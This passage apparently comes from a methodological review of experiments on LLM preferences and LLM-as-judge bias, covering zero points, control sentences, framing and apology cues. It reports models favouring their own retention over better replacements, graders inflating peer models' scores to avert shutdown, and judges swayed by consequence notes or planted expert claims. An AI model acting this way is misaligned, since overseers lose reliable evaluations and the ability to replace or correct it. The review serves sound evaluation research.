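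Dropping answers is riskier when some models or questions lose more of them than others. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, put the same 15 outcomes, such as shutdown and loss of memory, to eight models in five question formats. A format that asked for an exchange rate between outcomes produced usable answers 71.9% of the time, compared with 92.3% for one that graded outcomes in words. Three models, including Claude Opus 4.8, gave too few usable answers to stay in the main analysis. Among the other five, 87.6% of the variation in preferences between models depended on the question format. The neutral option is one feature of a format, but this result is a good reason not to compare models across studies that handle it differently.

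### Tasks that mark zero

Preference scores have no natural zero, so Anthropic used a neutral task to set one. For the system card of Claude Opus 4, the report on its safety tests, Anthropic offered the model pairs of tasks and told it to complete whichever it preferred. The list included opt-out tasks, such as "Do nothing" and "Discontinue this interaction", and free-choice tasks, such as "Do anything you like". After 75 rounds, Anthropic set the average Elo rating of the opt-out tasks to zero, so a negative rating means that Claude would generally rather stop than do the task.

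On this scale, 87.2% of harmful tasks scored below zero, compared with 7.9% of tasks with a positive impact. Ninety per cent of the positive and ambiguous tasks combined scored above zero. Claude also preferred free-choice tasks to prescribed ones and slightly preferred easier tasks. Anthropic later let some Claude models end certain conversations, citing the aversion to harm it had found in these tests.

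The opt-out is a real alternative, so this zero is easier to interpret than the average of an arbitrary list. But the opt-out may not be neutral. Developers train models to help, so Claude may avoid doing nothing almost regardless of the alternative. The zero would then be too low, and tasks Claude mildly dislikes would score above it. That would make the 90% figure weaker evidence that Claude likes ordinary work. It would also strengthen the evidence that Claude dislikes the harmful tasks, because they lost even to an option it tends to avoid.

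An independent experiment tested GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 on the ten example tasks Anthropic had published, plus "Do nothing" and "Do anything you like". The models chose between tasks but did not carry them out. They answered either in free text, which let them decline both tasks, or in a structured format that forced a choice. With "Do nothing" set to zero, each task's rating had the same sign for both models and in both formats, but the sizes differed considerably. In free text, the models often refused to choose between two harmful tasks, which left the ratings at the bottom of the scale very uncertain. Forcing a choice provides the missing comparisons, but the model may not have any preference between two harmful tasks.

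The experiment also offered sequences of two tasks. A sequence's rating roughly tracked the sum of its tasks' ratings, but Haiku rated the "Do nothing" option below many single tasks and above sequences of those same tasks. If that option marked the zero point between liked and disliked tasks, two liked tasks in a row should also rate above it. Perhaps length itself lowers a sequence's rating, or "Do nothing" means something different beside a longer list. Either way, the zero point from one design does not automatically apply to another.

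The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026) locates a zero point that separates a model's good experiences from its bad ones. As Williams (2026) describes in *Do bots feel bad?*, the researchers placed two conversations in a model's context, formatted as if the model had taken part in them, and asked which had made it "more happy / less sad". They then fitted utility scores to the forced answers. Creative and intellectual work scored +1.32, and attempts to trick the model into breaking its rules scored −1.63. Legal and compliance tasks (+0.13), nonsensical input (−0.04) and writing bad news (−0.12) scored much closer to zero, so a small shift in the zero point would change which of them count as bad experiences. It could also change the Center's index of how happy each model is, which measures the share of experiences that are not confidently negative.

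The researchers also asked models to rate single conversations from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning "neither happy nor unhappy". Across 42 models, these ratings had an average correlation of 0.47 with the pairwise choices. This moderately supports the ordering but not the zero point, because adding a constant to every score leaves a correlation unchanged. A better check would be whether conversations rated 4 also score near zero. Williams's more basic objection is that such tests do not separate pleasure from preferences, value judgements or role-play. For example, a model could rank a friendly conversation above an abusive one even if neither had affected it.

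Studies of purchases can set the utility of buying nothing to zero without telling the model. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) does this when it asks for the highest price worth paying for an item. If *v* is the price at which buying and not buying are equally attractive, then U(*x*) − *v* = 0, and the item's utility equals that price. The equation holds for the model's answer only if the model takes "maximum amount" in the prompt to mean *v*.

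### Pairs with nothing to choose between

In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) gave three open models pairs of answers that were both empty, both blank spaces or identical, and allowed a tie. Any preference in such a comparison comes from the judge. The title refers to the small current that a light sensor produces even in complete darkness, which engineers need to measure before they trust a faint reading.

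They also built harder cases from ten tasks, writing a checklist of requirements for each task and answers of similar length that met different numbers of them. If only the checklist matters, two answers that meet the same requirements in different words should tie. Showing each pair in both orders reveals whether a judge keeps choosing the same answer or the same position.

| Judge | Names a winner between empty or identical answers | Names a winner between equally good answers | Same answer wins in both orders | Same slot wins in both orders |
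|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67% | 100% | 3% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0% | 99% | 45% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0% | 26% | 0% | 8% |

The last two columns give shares of the equally good pairs. The smaller Qwen model never preferred one of two identical answers, so a test that used only identical answers would have found no bias. But it almost always preferred one of two differently worded answers that were equally good. In 53% of these pairs, its choice depended on the order of the answers, and swapping the order would cancel that effect. Swapping would not correct another 45%, where the judge consistently favoured one wording. Tests of coherence cannot detect this kind of stable bias, and the experimenters could see it only because they already knew that the right answer was a tie.

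Telling a judge to be stricter can reduce false preferences, but it can also make the judge miss real differences. Usami and colleagues instructed Qwen2.5 32B to declare a tie whenever two answers differed only in wording, style or length. Its false preferences between equally good answers fell from 26% to zero. But when one answer met one more requirement than the other, the share of correct verdicts fell from 94% to 50%, and the rest were all ties. When the answers differed by five requirements, the judge was right every time, with or without this instruction. Usami and colleagues conclude that the instruction changed the judge's threshold for naming a winner but did not improve its ability to tell answers apart (its resolution).

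A simple model from signal detection theory supports this reading. It assumes that the judge perceives the difference between two answers with some random error and names a winner only if the perceived difference exceeds a threshold. Both are measured here in standard deviations of the error. Under the original prompt, a false-preference rate of 26% implies a threshold of 1.13. For the judge to detect a one-requirement difference 94% of the time, that difference must be 1.13 + 1.55, or about 2.7. Under the strict prompt, the judge detects the same difference half the time, so the threshold must have risen to about 2.7 as well. At that threshold, the model predicts false preferences in 0.7% of comparisons between equal answers, which is less than one in the 120 that Usami and colleagues ran, and they observed none. A higher threshold is therefore enough to explain the results.

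The best threshold depends on the purpose. A study that claims a model has a particular preference should use a strict threshold, because false preferences would undermine the claim. A study that ranks hundreds of tasks may do better with a loose one, since weak preferences still carry information and random errors average out. The evidence comes from three judges and artificial checklists, so the percentages will not apply to other judges, but the test is easy to repeat.

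Offering a subject model two copies of the same task would also be useful, because it could help explain position bias. Suppose the model from the earlier poem example is offered the same poem task twice. If being listed first makes any option more attractive by a fixed amount, the model should pick the first copy about 71% of the time. If the model defaults to the first option only when it is indifferent, it should pick the first copy every time.

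### Neutral roles

Sometimes the neutral condition is a role the model plays. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini et al., 2026) tells a model that it is an AI system in use at a company and asks whether a system with better test scores should replace it. The same model then sees the same scores but is told that it is the proposed replacement. A model shows *self-preservation bias* on this test if it recommends keeping the old system when it plays the old system, but switching when it plays the new one. Across 1,000 scenarios, Qwen3-30B-Instruct did this 77% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did it 3.5% of the time. Most of the 23 models exceeded 40%.

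The contradiction alone does not show which role distorts the decision. The model might be too opposed to replacement when it plays the old system, or too favorable to it when it plays the new one. To separate these, the model is also asked to compare the two systems as an outsider. Qwen3-30B-Instruct agreed with its own outsider answer in about 86% of scenarios when it played the new system, but in only 32% when it played the old one. For this model, most of the distortion seems to come from playing the old system.

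The outsider's verdict may not be correct. When the new system was only slightly better, the outsider often favoured keeping the old one too, which is reasonable because switching has drawbacks. Similarity to the outsider can also be misleading. Migliarini and colleagues found that some small models decided much as an outsider would because they did not understand that "your system" referred to them.

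The control is also flawed. The outsider has no system prompt and gets both sets of scores in one message, whereas the other two roles have a system prompt that assigns an identity and lists that system's own scores. Some of the gap may come from having any assigned identity. A closer control would use a system prompt of the same length and form but assign a role with nothing at stake, such as an auditor from another company.

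### Why the control needs a sentence of its own

The same flaw appears whenever an experiment adds text to one condition and nothing to the other. Suppose a model chooses the poem over the temperatures 75% of the time. A researcher adds the sentence "A hospital will rely on the result of this task", and the rate falls to 60%. The mention of a hospital may not account for all 15 points, because the new prompt is also longer, the question is further from the options, and the model may treat any extra remark as a hint.

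To separate these effects, the researcher needs a third prompt with a bland sentence of the same length in the same place, such as "A spreadsheet will store the result of this task". If the model then chooses the poem 68% of the time, the 15 points divide as follows:

total effect = (bland sentence − no sentence) + (hospital sentence − bland sentence)

−15 = −7 + −8

Only the 8 points are evidence about hospitals. This comparison matters most in experiments on wording about stakes and danger, because the effect of that wording may be no larger than the effect of adding any sentence.

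Length affects some models much more than others, so a researcher can't assume its effect is negligible. *Signal or Noise?* (2026) tested written guidance for AI agents that build websites, using an irrelevant block of the same length as a control. The guidance lowered Claude Sonnet's performance by 4.2 percentage points, of which the extra length accounted for 3.3. For GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek, the extra length did almost no harm, and the loss came from the content of the guidance. Without the control, a researcher could not have told which models were affected by length and which by content.

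Other experiments differ on how much the content of added text matters. In *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?* (2026), neutral paragraphs barely affected how accurately two models answered questions about images, while persuasive paragraphs of similar length caused large drops. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) measured how often AI agents persuaded one another. Replacing an agent's reasoning with meaningless padding of the same length reduced its success rate only from 65.8% to 62.3%, and replacing the reasoning with one repeated conclusion raised the rate to 70.9%.

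That last result shows why the control needs to be built carefully. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) replaces a model's earlier replies with neutral text, repeated until it has as many words as the original. This matches the length exactly, but a model may react to the odd repetition. A control sentence should be ordinary prose with the same length, position and grammar as the sentence being tested.

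Even then, a bland sentence is only one of many that could have been used. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) compares two plain instructions for the same judging task. One opens by calling the model "an impartial judge", and the other asks it to act as "a fair and unbiased evaluator". Both sound neutral, but the second also includes an instruction to think step by step, which may well change the judge's verdicts. Researchers can guard against this by writing several bland versions and measuring how much the results differ between them. If the poem's rate differs by 6 points between two bland sentences, an 8-point effect of the hospital sentence is not very convincing.

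## How risk-related wording shifts a judge

A judge's verdicts can change even when the answers it reads stay the same, which is called a *verdict shift*. One possible cause is risk-related wording, meaning text about danger, loss, harm or serious consequences, like the earlier sentence about the hospital. Experimenters have introduced such wording by telling the judge what its verdict would lead to, stating the same odds as a gain or as a loss, or adding a safety-sounding phrase, such as an apology, to the answer being judged.

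A finding about one kind of risk-related wording may not hold for the others. A model's fate has no bearing on whether its answer is safe, so a fair judge should ignore it. Restating the odds doesn't change the information, so the advice should stay the same. An apology is harder to handle because it is part of the answer, and the judge has to read it before deciding that it makes no difference.

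### What the verdict will lead to

In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges are more lenient toward a model when a bad verdict would have consequences for it. They fixed a set of 1,520 responses before judging began. Most respond to prompts from HarmBench and WildGuard that try to elicit harmful answers, and the rest respond to ordinary questions from MT-Bench. Sound answers, subtly flawed answers, refusals and plainly harmful answers each make up a quarter of the set. One subtly flawed answer explains which household chemicals react dangerously but leaves out the safety advice.

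Three judges labelled every response safe or unsafe. Qwen2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V3 answered directly, while the third, a 32-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, wrote out its reasoning first. In the baseline condition, the system prompt said only that the judge was a helpful AI assistant. The other three conditions each added a note headed "IMPORTANT CONTEXT". One note said that models with low scores would be retrained, another that they would be permanently removed, and the last that models with high scores would be released to millions of users. With 1,520 responses, three judges and four conditions, the experiment produced 18,240 judgements.

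Gupta and colleagues define the verdict shift in condition *c* as

Δ*V* = (100 / *N*) × Σᵢ (*v*ᵢ in condition *c* − *v*ᵢ in the baseline),

where *N* is the number of responses and *v*ᵢ is 1 if the judge labels response *i* unsafe and 0 if it labels it safe. This is the change in the percentage of unsafe verdicts, so a negative number means that the judge became more lenient.

The paper's headline result is a 9.8-point drop in the share of the flawed HarmBench answers that the reasoning judge labelled unsafe, from 33.1% in the baseline to 23.3% when the note promised deployment. The abstract links this figure to threats of retraining or decommissioning, but on the same answers those threats produced drops of 7.1 and 2.3 points, respectively.

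Gupta and colleagues conclude that flawed answers are the most susceptible because they are ambiguous. That is plausible, but percentages exaggerate the contrast. Qwen judged 38.7% of flawed HarmBench answers unsafe without the promise of deployment and 34.7% with it. For plainly harmful answers, the rate fell from 96% to 92%. Both falls are 4 points, but in log-odds the first is 0.17 and the second is 0.74. The number of plainly harmful answers that Qwen passed as safe doubled, from 6 to 12 out of 150, which matters more for a safety test than a few changed verdicts on debatable answers.

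### Whether the consequence caused the shift

Gupta and colleagues base their main statistical argument on 72 comparisons from the HarmBench and WildGuard results, one for each combination of judge, dataset, type of response and added note. They report that 58 show no shift or a shift towards leniency, which would be very unlikely if shifts in both directions were equally common. But the absence of a shift is not evidence of leniency. The full results also contain 46 lenient shifts, 10 zeros and 16 shifts towards strictness, so the correct count is 56, not 58. Six of the zeros come from refusals that Qwen always labelled safe, so it had no room to become more lenient there.

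The comparisons also share baselines, so if a judge happened to be unusually strict in one baseline run, all three notes would appear to make it more lenient. Averaging over the notes gives one result for each of the 24 baselines: 17 show leniency, 5 show strictness and 2 show no change. If both directions were equally likely, 17 or more of the 22 results that changed would show leniency about 0.8% of the time. The lean towards leniency therefore remains after accounting for shared baselines, although the 24 results are not fully independent because the three judges read the same responses.

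It does not survive equally well everywhere, as the counts for each judge show.

| Judge | HarmBench: lenient / no change / stricter | WildGuard: lenient / no change / stricter |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9 / 3 / 0 | 1 / 6 / 5 |
| Reasoning judge (32B) | 11 / 0 / 1 | 5 / 0 / 7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10 / 0 / 2 | 10 / 1 / 1 |

On HarmBench all three judges became more lenient, with an average shift of −2.7 points. On WildGuard the average shift was −0.5 points, and only DeepSeek-V3 clearly became more lenient. The paper reports average shifts across the two datasets of −2.2 to −3.5 points, depending on the judge and note, but averages computed from its full results range from −0.3 to −2.6, with an overall mean of −1.6.

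The notes did not make judges more lenient towards everything they read. On MT-Bench, which the tally leaves out, all nine comparisons involving refusals moved towards strictness. DeepSeek-V3, for instance, labelled 55% of refusals unsafe in the baseline and 66% when the note threatened decommissioning. Refusing an ordinary question is unhelpful rather than dangerous, so the judges may have used "unsafe" to mean "bad".

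Some of the shifts may be noise. The reasoning judge gave one verdict per response and condition at a temperature of 0.6, which makes its choice of tokens partly random. Judges can be inconsistent even at temperature zero. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts and then reran the identical setup. The overall score moved by about one point, but the outcome changed on 21.2% of the prompts. If the same share of 150 safety verdicts changed at random, the percentage of unsafe verdicts would typically move by 3.8 points between runs. With that much noise, there would be about a 28% chance that at least one of 72 comparisons would show a lenient shift of 9.8 points or more. If only 5% of verdicts changed, the typical movement would be 1.8 points, and a 9.8-point shift would be very unlikely to occur by chance. Rerunning the baseline would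 have shown which case applies. *JudgeSense* (2026) includes this check by comparing each judge's agreement across rewordings of a request with its agreement across repeated runs of the same wording. Even compared with that baseline, rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks across 25 judges.

The larger problem is that Gupta and colleagues did not test a neutral note of the same length. The baseline system prompt is six words long, while each note adds 25 to 30 words, the heading "IMPORTANT CONTEXT" and a statement about the purpose of the evaluation. As with the earlier sentence about the hospital, part of the shift may come from adding any text at all.

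Without that control, the three notes can only be compared with one another, and their effects do not match their meanings well. The promise of deployment made judges more lenient on average, although Gupta and colleagues expected it to make them stricter, presumably because a mistake would then reach millions of people. They suggest that any high-stakes context triggers a trained tendency to avoid conflict. A judge that favoured the model under evaluation would also be lenient in all three conditions, since deployment is a reward. But such a judge should be more lenient when the threat is more severe, and the average shift was −2.2 points for retraining and only −1.3 for permanent removal. If adding any note at all made judges more lenient, that would explain the shared direction just as well as either theory.

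Gupta and colleagues also searched 4,560 of the reasoning judge's traces, the text it wrote before each verdict, for signs that it had noticed the consequence. They found none, and infer that the notes influence verdicts in a way that reading the traces cannot reveal.

A keyword search is weak support for that. It would miss a sentence such as "this audit seems important", because none of those words is on the list. The list does include common words such as "production" and "consequence", which should occasionally appear in reasoning about drugs, weapons or chemicals, whatever the system prompt contained. Finding no matches in thousands of traces is therefore odd, and the search may not have worked properly. The published results also account for only 3,460 of the reasoning judge's 4,560 verdicts under the three notes. Planting an acknowledgement in a few traces and searching for it would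 test the method. If some of the shifts are noise, there may also have been no influence to mention in those traces.

Judges that act as agents may distort their scores more deliberately. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports a Berkeley study in which models graded other models and inflated the scores of poor performers to keep them above the shutdown threshold. The prompts did not mention protecting the other model. *I'm Sorry Hal I Can't Say That* (2026) relays one possible explanation from the researchers, that safety training against causing harm may extend too far and cover deleting another AI system. In *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication, GPT-4.1-mini extracted the final scores from transcripts, which is a simpler task than judging the work itself.

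This supports the general worry about consequences, but it does not confirm the small shifts in *Context Over Content*. An agent that knows the shutdown threshold can aim for a score just above it, but Gupta and colleagues' judges labelled isolated responses, and nobody told them how many unsafe verdicts would lead to consequences for a model.

### The same odds as a gain or a loss

Statements about odds allow a cleaner experiment, because a researcher can change the wording without changing the facts. For *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) wrote 240 scenarios about health, money, careers and legal disputes. In one, a user is thinking of investing $8,000 of their $20,000 savings in a friend's startup. The gain version gives a 60% chance that this will lead to a positive financial outcome, and the loss version gives a 40% chance that it will not. A third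 version states the probability of success more plainly. They wrote each scenario in all three versions at four probabilities of success, from 20% to 80%, which produced 2,880 prompts.

Seven models answered each prompt with "yes", "no" or "uncertain". Answers to the gain and loss versions differed in 32.4% of the 6,644 complete groups, where a group is one model's answers to the versions of one scenario at one probability. The rate was 63% for GPT-4o-mini, 33% for GPT-5 and 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

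Nearly all of these changes (98.1%) involved "uncertain", and only 42 groups, or 0.6% of groups, switched between "yes" and "no". In 1,301 groups, the model answered "uncertain" to the gain version and "no" to the loss version. In another 681, it answered "yes" to the gain version and "uncertain" to the loss version. Those two patterns make up 92% of the changes, and in both the loss wording made the advice more cautious.

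Discarding neutral answers would therefore have hidden nearly the whole effect. If only "yes" and "no" had been allowed, the measured effect might have been large or small, depending on how the models answered when uncertain.

The effect also shows up in the tone of the advice. On a scale from 1 to 5, the models rated the proposed action 0.285 points riskier in the loss version. Three people who did not know which version they were reading rated 140 pairs of replies, and they also rated the replies to the loss version as presenting more risk, by 0.27 points. The gap in the models' own ratings was widest when success was unlikely, at 0.54 points for a 20% chance compared with 0.11 for an 80% chance.

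Unlike Gupta and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues measured how often a model's answer changed when the same prompt was repeated. For three models and 32 scenarios, they rewrote the prompts in a conversational style and ran each one three times. Answers differed 7.1% of the time between repeats of the same version and 34.3% of the time between gain and loss versions, so random variation explains only a small part of the difference between gain and loss versions.

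They also tried to remove the effect by restating the odds in one form that gave both the chance of success and the chance of failure. The rate of changed answers fell from 34.2% to 6.7%. However, the restated gain and loss versions contain the same sentence about the odds, so the two prompts are effectively the same, and the remaining 6.7% is about what repeated runs produce anyway. The procedure is useful in practice because it removes the difference in framing, but it does not make the model less sensitive to framing or show that its advice is better. The shared sentence still puts success first, and a version that put failure first might lead to different advice.

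A more demanding test kept the wording unchanged and instructed the models to work out both probabilities and base their advice on them. The rate of changes fell only to 22.8%. As with Padolsey's instruction to avoid position bias, asking the models to be fair was less effective than controlling the input.

### Why an emotional story may change nothing

Chun and Elkins (2026), in *The Paradox of Robustness*, found almost no effect in an experiment that might seem similar. They gave eight models nine cases with explicit rules. In one case, a mortgage refinancing requires a credit score of at least 680 and the applicant has 672, so the right decision is to deny. One version of the prompt adds a vivid story of housing insecurity and personal danger. The control version adds a passage of nearly the same length about an irrelevant subject, such as a botanical garden.

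Across the eight models, the emotional stories changed the approval rate by −0.1 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to +1.4. The decision differed in 2.9% of matched pairs, about equally often in each direction. The models still responded to relevant facts. When the researchers changed one, such as by raising the credit score to 700, the models made the right decision 82% of the time overall and at least 97% of the time in the financial and medical cases.

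The rules told the models to disregard personal stories, which might explain the result. Chun and Elkins therefore removed those rules and placed the story among the facts of the case. The shift was then +2.4 points, with an interval from −1.1 to +5.8, so a small effect remains possible. Seven of the eight models did obey an inserted order to approve the application regardless, so some text in the prompt could change their decisions.

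Both studies can be right because they asked for different kinds of decision. In the mortgage case, the credit score of 672 determines the answer and the story is irrelevant. No rule determines whether someone should put $8,000 into a startup with a 60% chance of success, and the model mainly has to weigh the odds. Chun and Elkins also allowed only two outcomes, whereas most of the changes Zhang and colleagues observed were moves into or out of "uncertain".

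Log-odds help explain why a clear rule can hide the effect of wording. The largest shift that Gupta and colleagues highlight, from 33.1% to 23.3%, is a drop of 0.49 in log-odds. The same drop would take a model that applies a rule correctly 99% of the time to 98.4%. That 0.6-point change would fall well within Chun and Elkins's confidence interval. Their null result shows that emotional stories rarely change clear decisions, but it doesn't rule out that the stories have some effect.

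Cases with no clear answer are a better test, but the evidence from them is weak. In three ambiguous scenarios, emotional stories raised approvals by 2.3 points (interval −2.7 to +7.1). In one of these, about whether a student had made "substantial progress", the increase was 8.2 points (interval −1.5 to +17.9). These data are compatible with no effect and with an effect as large as the one in *Context Over Content*.

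Chun and Elkins also read the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, the model that Gupta and colleagues' reasoning judge imitates. In every trace from the emotional condition, the model mentioned the story and explicitly set it aside. This makes it more puzzling that Gupta and colleagues' judge never mentioned the note about consequences in its reasoning. The difference may arise because the story is part of the case the model has to decide, while the note is in the system prompt. Still, the DeepSeek-R1 traces show that a reasoning model of this type can discuss irrelevant context openly and give the right answer.

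### Apologies and other safe-sounding phrases

In *Safer or Luckier?* (March 2025), Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested whether judges mistake safe-sounding language for safety. Models often apologise when they refuse a harmful request, so apologies and safe answers tend to occur together. A judge that has learned this association might reward an apology even when harmful content follows it.

One test gave the judge pairs of nearly identical answers and asked it to say which was safer or declare a tie. For example, one answer was a list of tweets promoting a conspiracy theory, and the other was the same list with an opening that apologised and claimed that a chatbot could not respond. The right verdict is a tie, because both answers contain the same harmful material.

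The researchers ran this test on 11 judges from five model families. They measured the net win rate, which is the percentage of comparisons the apologetic copy won minus the percentage it lost. They reported a maximum of 98%, but their full results show 97% for the most affected judge, GPT-4 Turbo. The rate was 83% for GPT-4o and 67% for Claude 3 Haiku. Command R Plus, made by the researchers' company, Cohere, was almost unaffected at −2%, but the smaller Command R favored the copy without the apology, at −49%.

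The two copies differ only in the apology, so even a slight preference for it can decide every comparison, just as slight preferences for wording decided the equally good pairs in Usami and colleagues' experiment. The 97% figure therefore does not mean that an apology outweighs everything else. In a second test, the judges compared answers from two different models, and the researchers added the apology to all of one model's answers. This changed the win rate by at most 15 points, which is still enough to change the order of two models of similar quality. The effect in an ordinary evaluation would usually be smaller again, because real models do not differ so completely in how often they apologise.

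Other phrases mattered less. Adding a fake source tended to make an answer look less safe, and a closing offer of further help made little difference to most judges. Lengthening an answer without changing its meaning moved win rates by at most two points when the judges compared different models. The order of the answers had the largest effect in that test, at up to 29 points.

Larger judges matched human verdicts more often than smaller ones, but they were not consistently more resistant to these phrases. If most of the safe answers in a test set contain apologies, a judge can agree with the human labels just by detecting apologies.

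Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant then combined judges into juries that decided by majority vote. The best jury consisted of Command R Plus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, which the researchers chose for their agreement with people, their resistance to the phrases and their opposing position biases. It was less biased than a typical individual judge or a jury of all the large models or all the small ones, but it was still somewhat sensitive to apologies and position.

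The three jurors' scores suggest why. When comparing different models' answers, Llama favoured the first position by 18 points and Claude the second by 16, so their votes often offset each other. But no juror disliked the apology. In the test with nearly identical pairs, Llama favoured it by 66% and Claude by 46%, and their two votes are a majority. A jury, even a larger one, can only cancel a bias that its members do not share. The researchers also selected the jurors using results from the same tests, so the jury might do less well against untested phrases.

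All 11 judges are now old. They may not represent current models, and more recent evidence uses a different kind of phrase.

### Claims that someone has already decided

*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested newer judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, on the work of AI agents. These judges can run code, query databases and inspect files to check whether an agent finished its task. The researchers planted a sentence in the judge's prompt claiming that an expert had already reviewed the work. A *severity cue* claimed that the agent had failed to meet some of the requirements, and a *leniency cue* claimed that it had met all of them.

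Each judge first assessed an item three times without a cue, and the majority verdict served as the baseline. The researchers then added a cue that contradicted this verdict, ran the judge three more times and again took the majority. They counted how often a correct verdict became incorrect.

| Dataset | Correct verdicts overturned by a severity cue | Correct verdicts overturned by a leniency cue |
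|---|---|---|
| Database tasks | 61% | 34% |
| File tasks | 50% | 18% |
| Web research | 53% | 14% |
| Terminal tasks | 28% | 5% |
| Software repairs | 21% | 36% |

On four of the five datasets, it was easier to get the judges to fail good work than to pass bad work. This may be because one unmet requirement is enough to fail a task, which gives a judge many possible grounds for failing it. Brown and colleagues suggest that the software repairs may be an exception because their records include passing tests, which are hard to dismiss, and because the judges may have seen this widely used dataset in training.

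This study includes a placebo, but only in a separate experiment and not for the pass-or-fail verdicts in the table. In that experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 read records of failed tasks and marked which of seven or nine types of error each one contained. A note that named a source but made no claim had about the same effect as a placebo note of equal length. A note claiming that errors were present had a much larger effect. When the note used the most confident wording, the judge marked 62% of the error types it had previously left unmarked, compared with 22% when the note called them only possible. The effect therefore depended on what the note claimed, which nobody can yet establish for the notes in *Context Over Content*.

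Placement also mattered. A strong claim had an effect of 77% on the same scale when it appeared in the system prompt, and 43% when it appeared in the record of the agent's work. The second placement is closer to an apology inside an answer, but the claim is still about the verdict itself. Such claims can still sway newer judges, but these results do not show whether an apology alone still would.

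The effect of a cue often appears in the judge's reasoning. In one case, an agent had to move 200 customer records into a database. The judge confirmed that all 200 had arrived, wrote that the evidence pointed to success, and then failed the agent because an expert had reported failure. Brown and colleagues call this over-trust, which accounted for 67% of Sonnet's harmful changes and 75% of Opus's.

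Deferring to an expert can be reasonable. Suppose a judge is right 75% of the time and treats experts as right 90% of the time. If the two disagree on a pass-or-fail question and their errors are independent, the odds favour the expert by 0.9 × 0.25 to 0.1 × 0.75, or 3 to 1. The judge can reasonably count the planted claim as evidence, since only the experimenters know it is worthless. This justification is weaker in the database case, where the judge had checked the result itself and was 99% confident without the cue.

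A simple remedy is to add an instruction saying that earlier reviews might be unreliable and that the judge should reach its own conclusion. With this instruction, the cue overturned 5% of Sonnet's correct verdicts, down from 18%, but it also corrected only 12% of its wrong verdicts, down from 30%.

Changes to a judge's scoring instructions can shift its verdicts even when they mention no danger or earlier review. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) found that detailed prompts reduced leniency by 28.9 percentage points across ten reasoning models.

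### From verdicts to a model's own preferences

All of these experiments concern judgements of text or work, decisions about other people's cases, or advice to a user. None tests whether risk-related wording changes what a model says it would rather do. They give good reason to expect that such wording could distort a measured preference, especially a weak one, but they do not show by how much.

An answer's safety does not depend on what will happen to the model that wrote it, so a judge that responds to that consequence is making an error. A model's preference between writing a poem and converting temperatures, however, may reasonably depend on the consequences. If a hospital needs the temperatures, a model with a preference for being useful has a reason to choose the conversion. A shift in its choice would then reveal something about its preferences, and treating the shift as bias would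 discard that information.

Restating the odds avoids this difficulty, because both versions give the model the same reasons. A researcher could offer a model a choice between the temperatures and a poem that has a 60% chance of pleasing the user, then describe the poem as having a 40% chance of not pleasing them. Any consistent difference between the two choice rates would be an effect of the wording. Adapting Buchanan and Foster's portfolio questions in the same way would help separate a model's attitude to risk, including any that training has given it, from its reaction to the word "loss".

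A researcher would need to present the tasks in both orders, run each version repeatedly, offer a neutral option and report the neutral answers rather than drop them. The experiment would also need more runs than many preference studies use. The researcher would have to run each version about 560 times to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 68% to 60% at the usual 5% significance level. Ten runs per question, as in *Utility Engineering*, can reveal a strong preference but would usually miss a shift of that size in a single pair of tasks.

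## When a model judges its own answers

Suppose a judge model compares its own answers with another model's and votes for its own 70% of the time. The rate alone doesn't show which of several explanations is right. The judge may have a self-preference bias, or its answers may be better. Its answers may also resemble what it would write anyway, and judges tend to favor familiar text. The judge may see a label that identifies its own answers. Or it may be unable to solve the question, in which case its vote is close to a guess.

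### Recognition and preference

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) examines whether models prefer their own text because they recognise it. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model summarised news articles from the XSUM and CNN/DailyMail datasets. Each model was then shown pairs containing one of its own summaries and one by another model or a person. In one test it had to pick the summary it had written, which measures *self-recognition*, and in another the summary it preferred. Each score is the average probability that the model gave to its own summary over both orders of the two summaries, so 0.5 means no lean either way.

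On XSUM, GPT-4 scored 0.67 for recognizing its own summaries and 0.71 for preferring them. On CNN/DailyMail, it scored 0.75 and 0.91. Llama 2 scored close to 0.5 throughout. Human raters chose GPT-4's summaries over GPT-3.5's only 57% of the time and over Llama 2's 63% of the time, so quality did not seem to explain all of GPT-4's preference for its own summaries.

The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 500 articles to recognise its own summaries. On CNN/DailyMail, its recognition score rose from 0.48 to 0.96 and its preference score from 0.43 to 0.97, although they had not trained it to prefer its own summaries. Across all the fine-tuned models, the relationship between the two scores was roughly linear. Panickssery and colleagues took this as initial evidence that recognition causes preference.

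Their control runs suggest a less interesting explanation, which is that training on one question may have taught the model to answer both questions alike. All the prompts had a similar layout and asked for "1" or "2", so a model trained to pick the longer of two summaries may keep doing so whatever the question is. The researchers also trained GPT-3.5 to do this, and it scored 0.17 for recognition and 0.19 for preference on CNN/DailyMail. They count this result in favour of their hypothesis because it falls on the same line, but answering both questions alike would produce a straight line even if recognition had no effect on preference.

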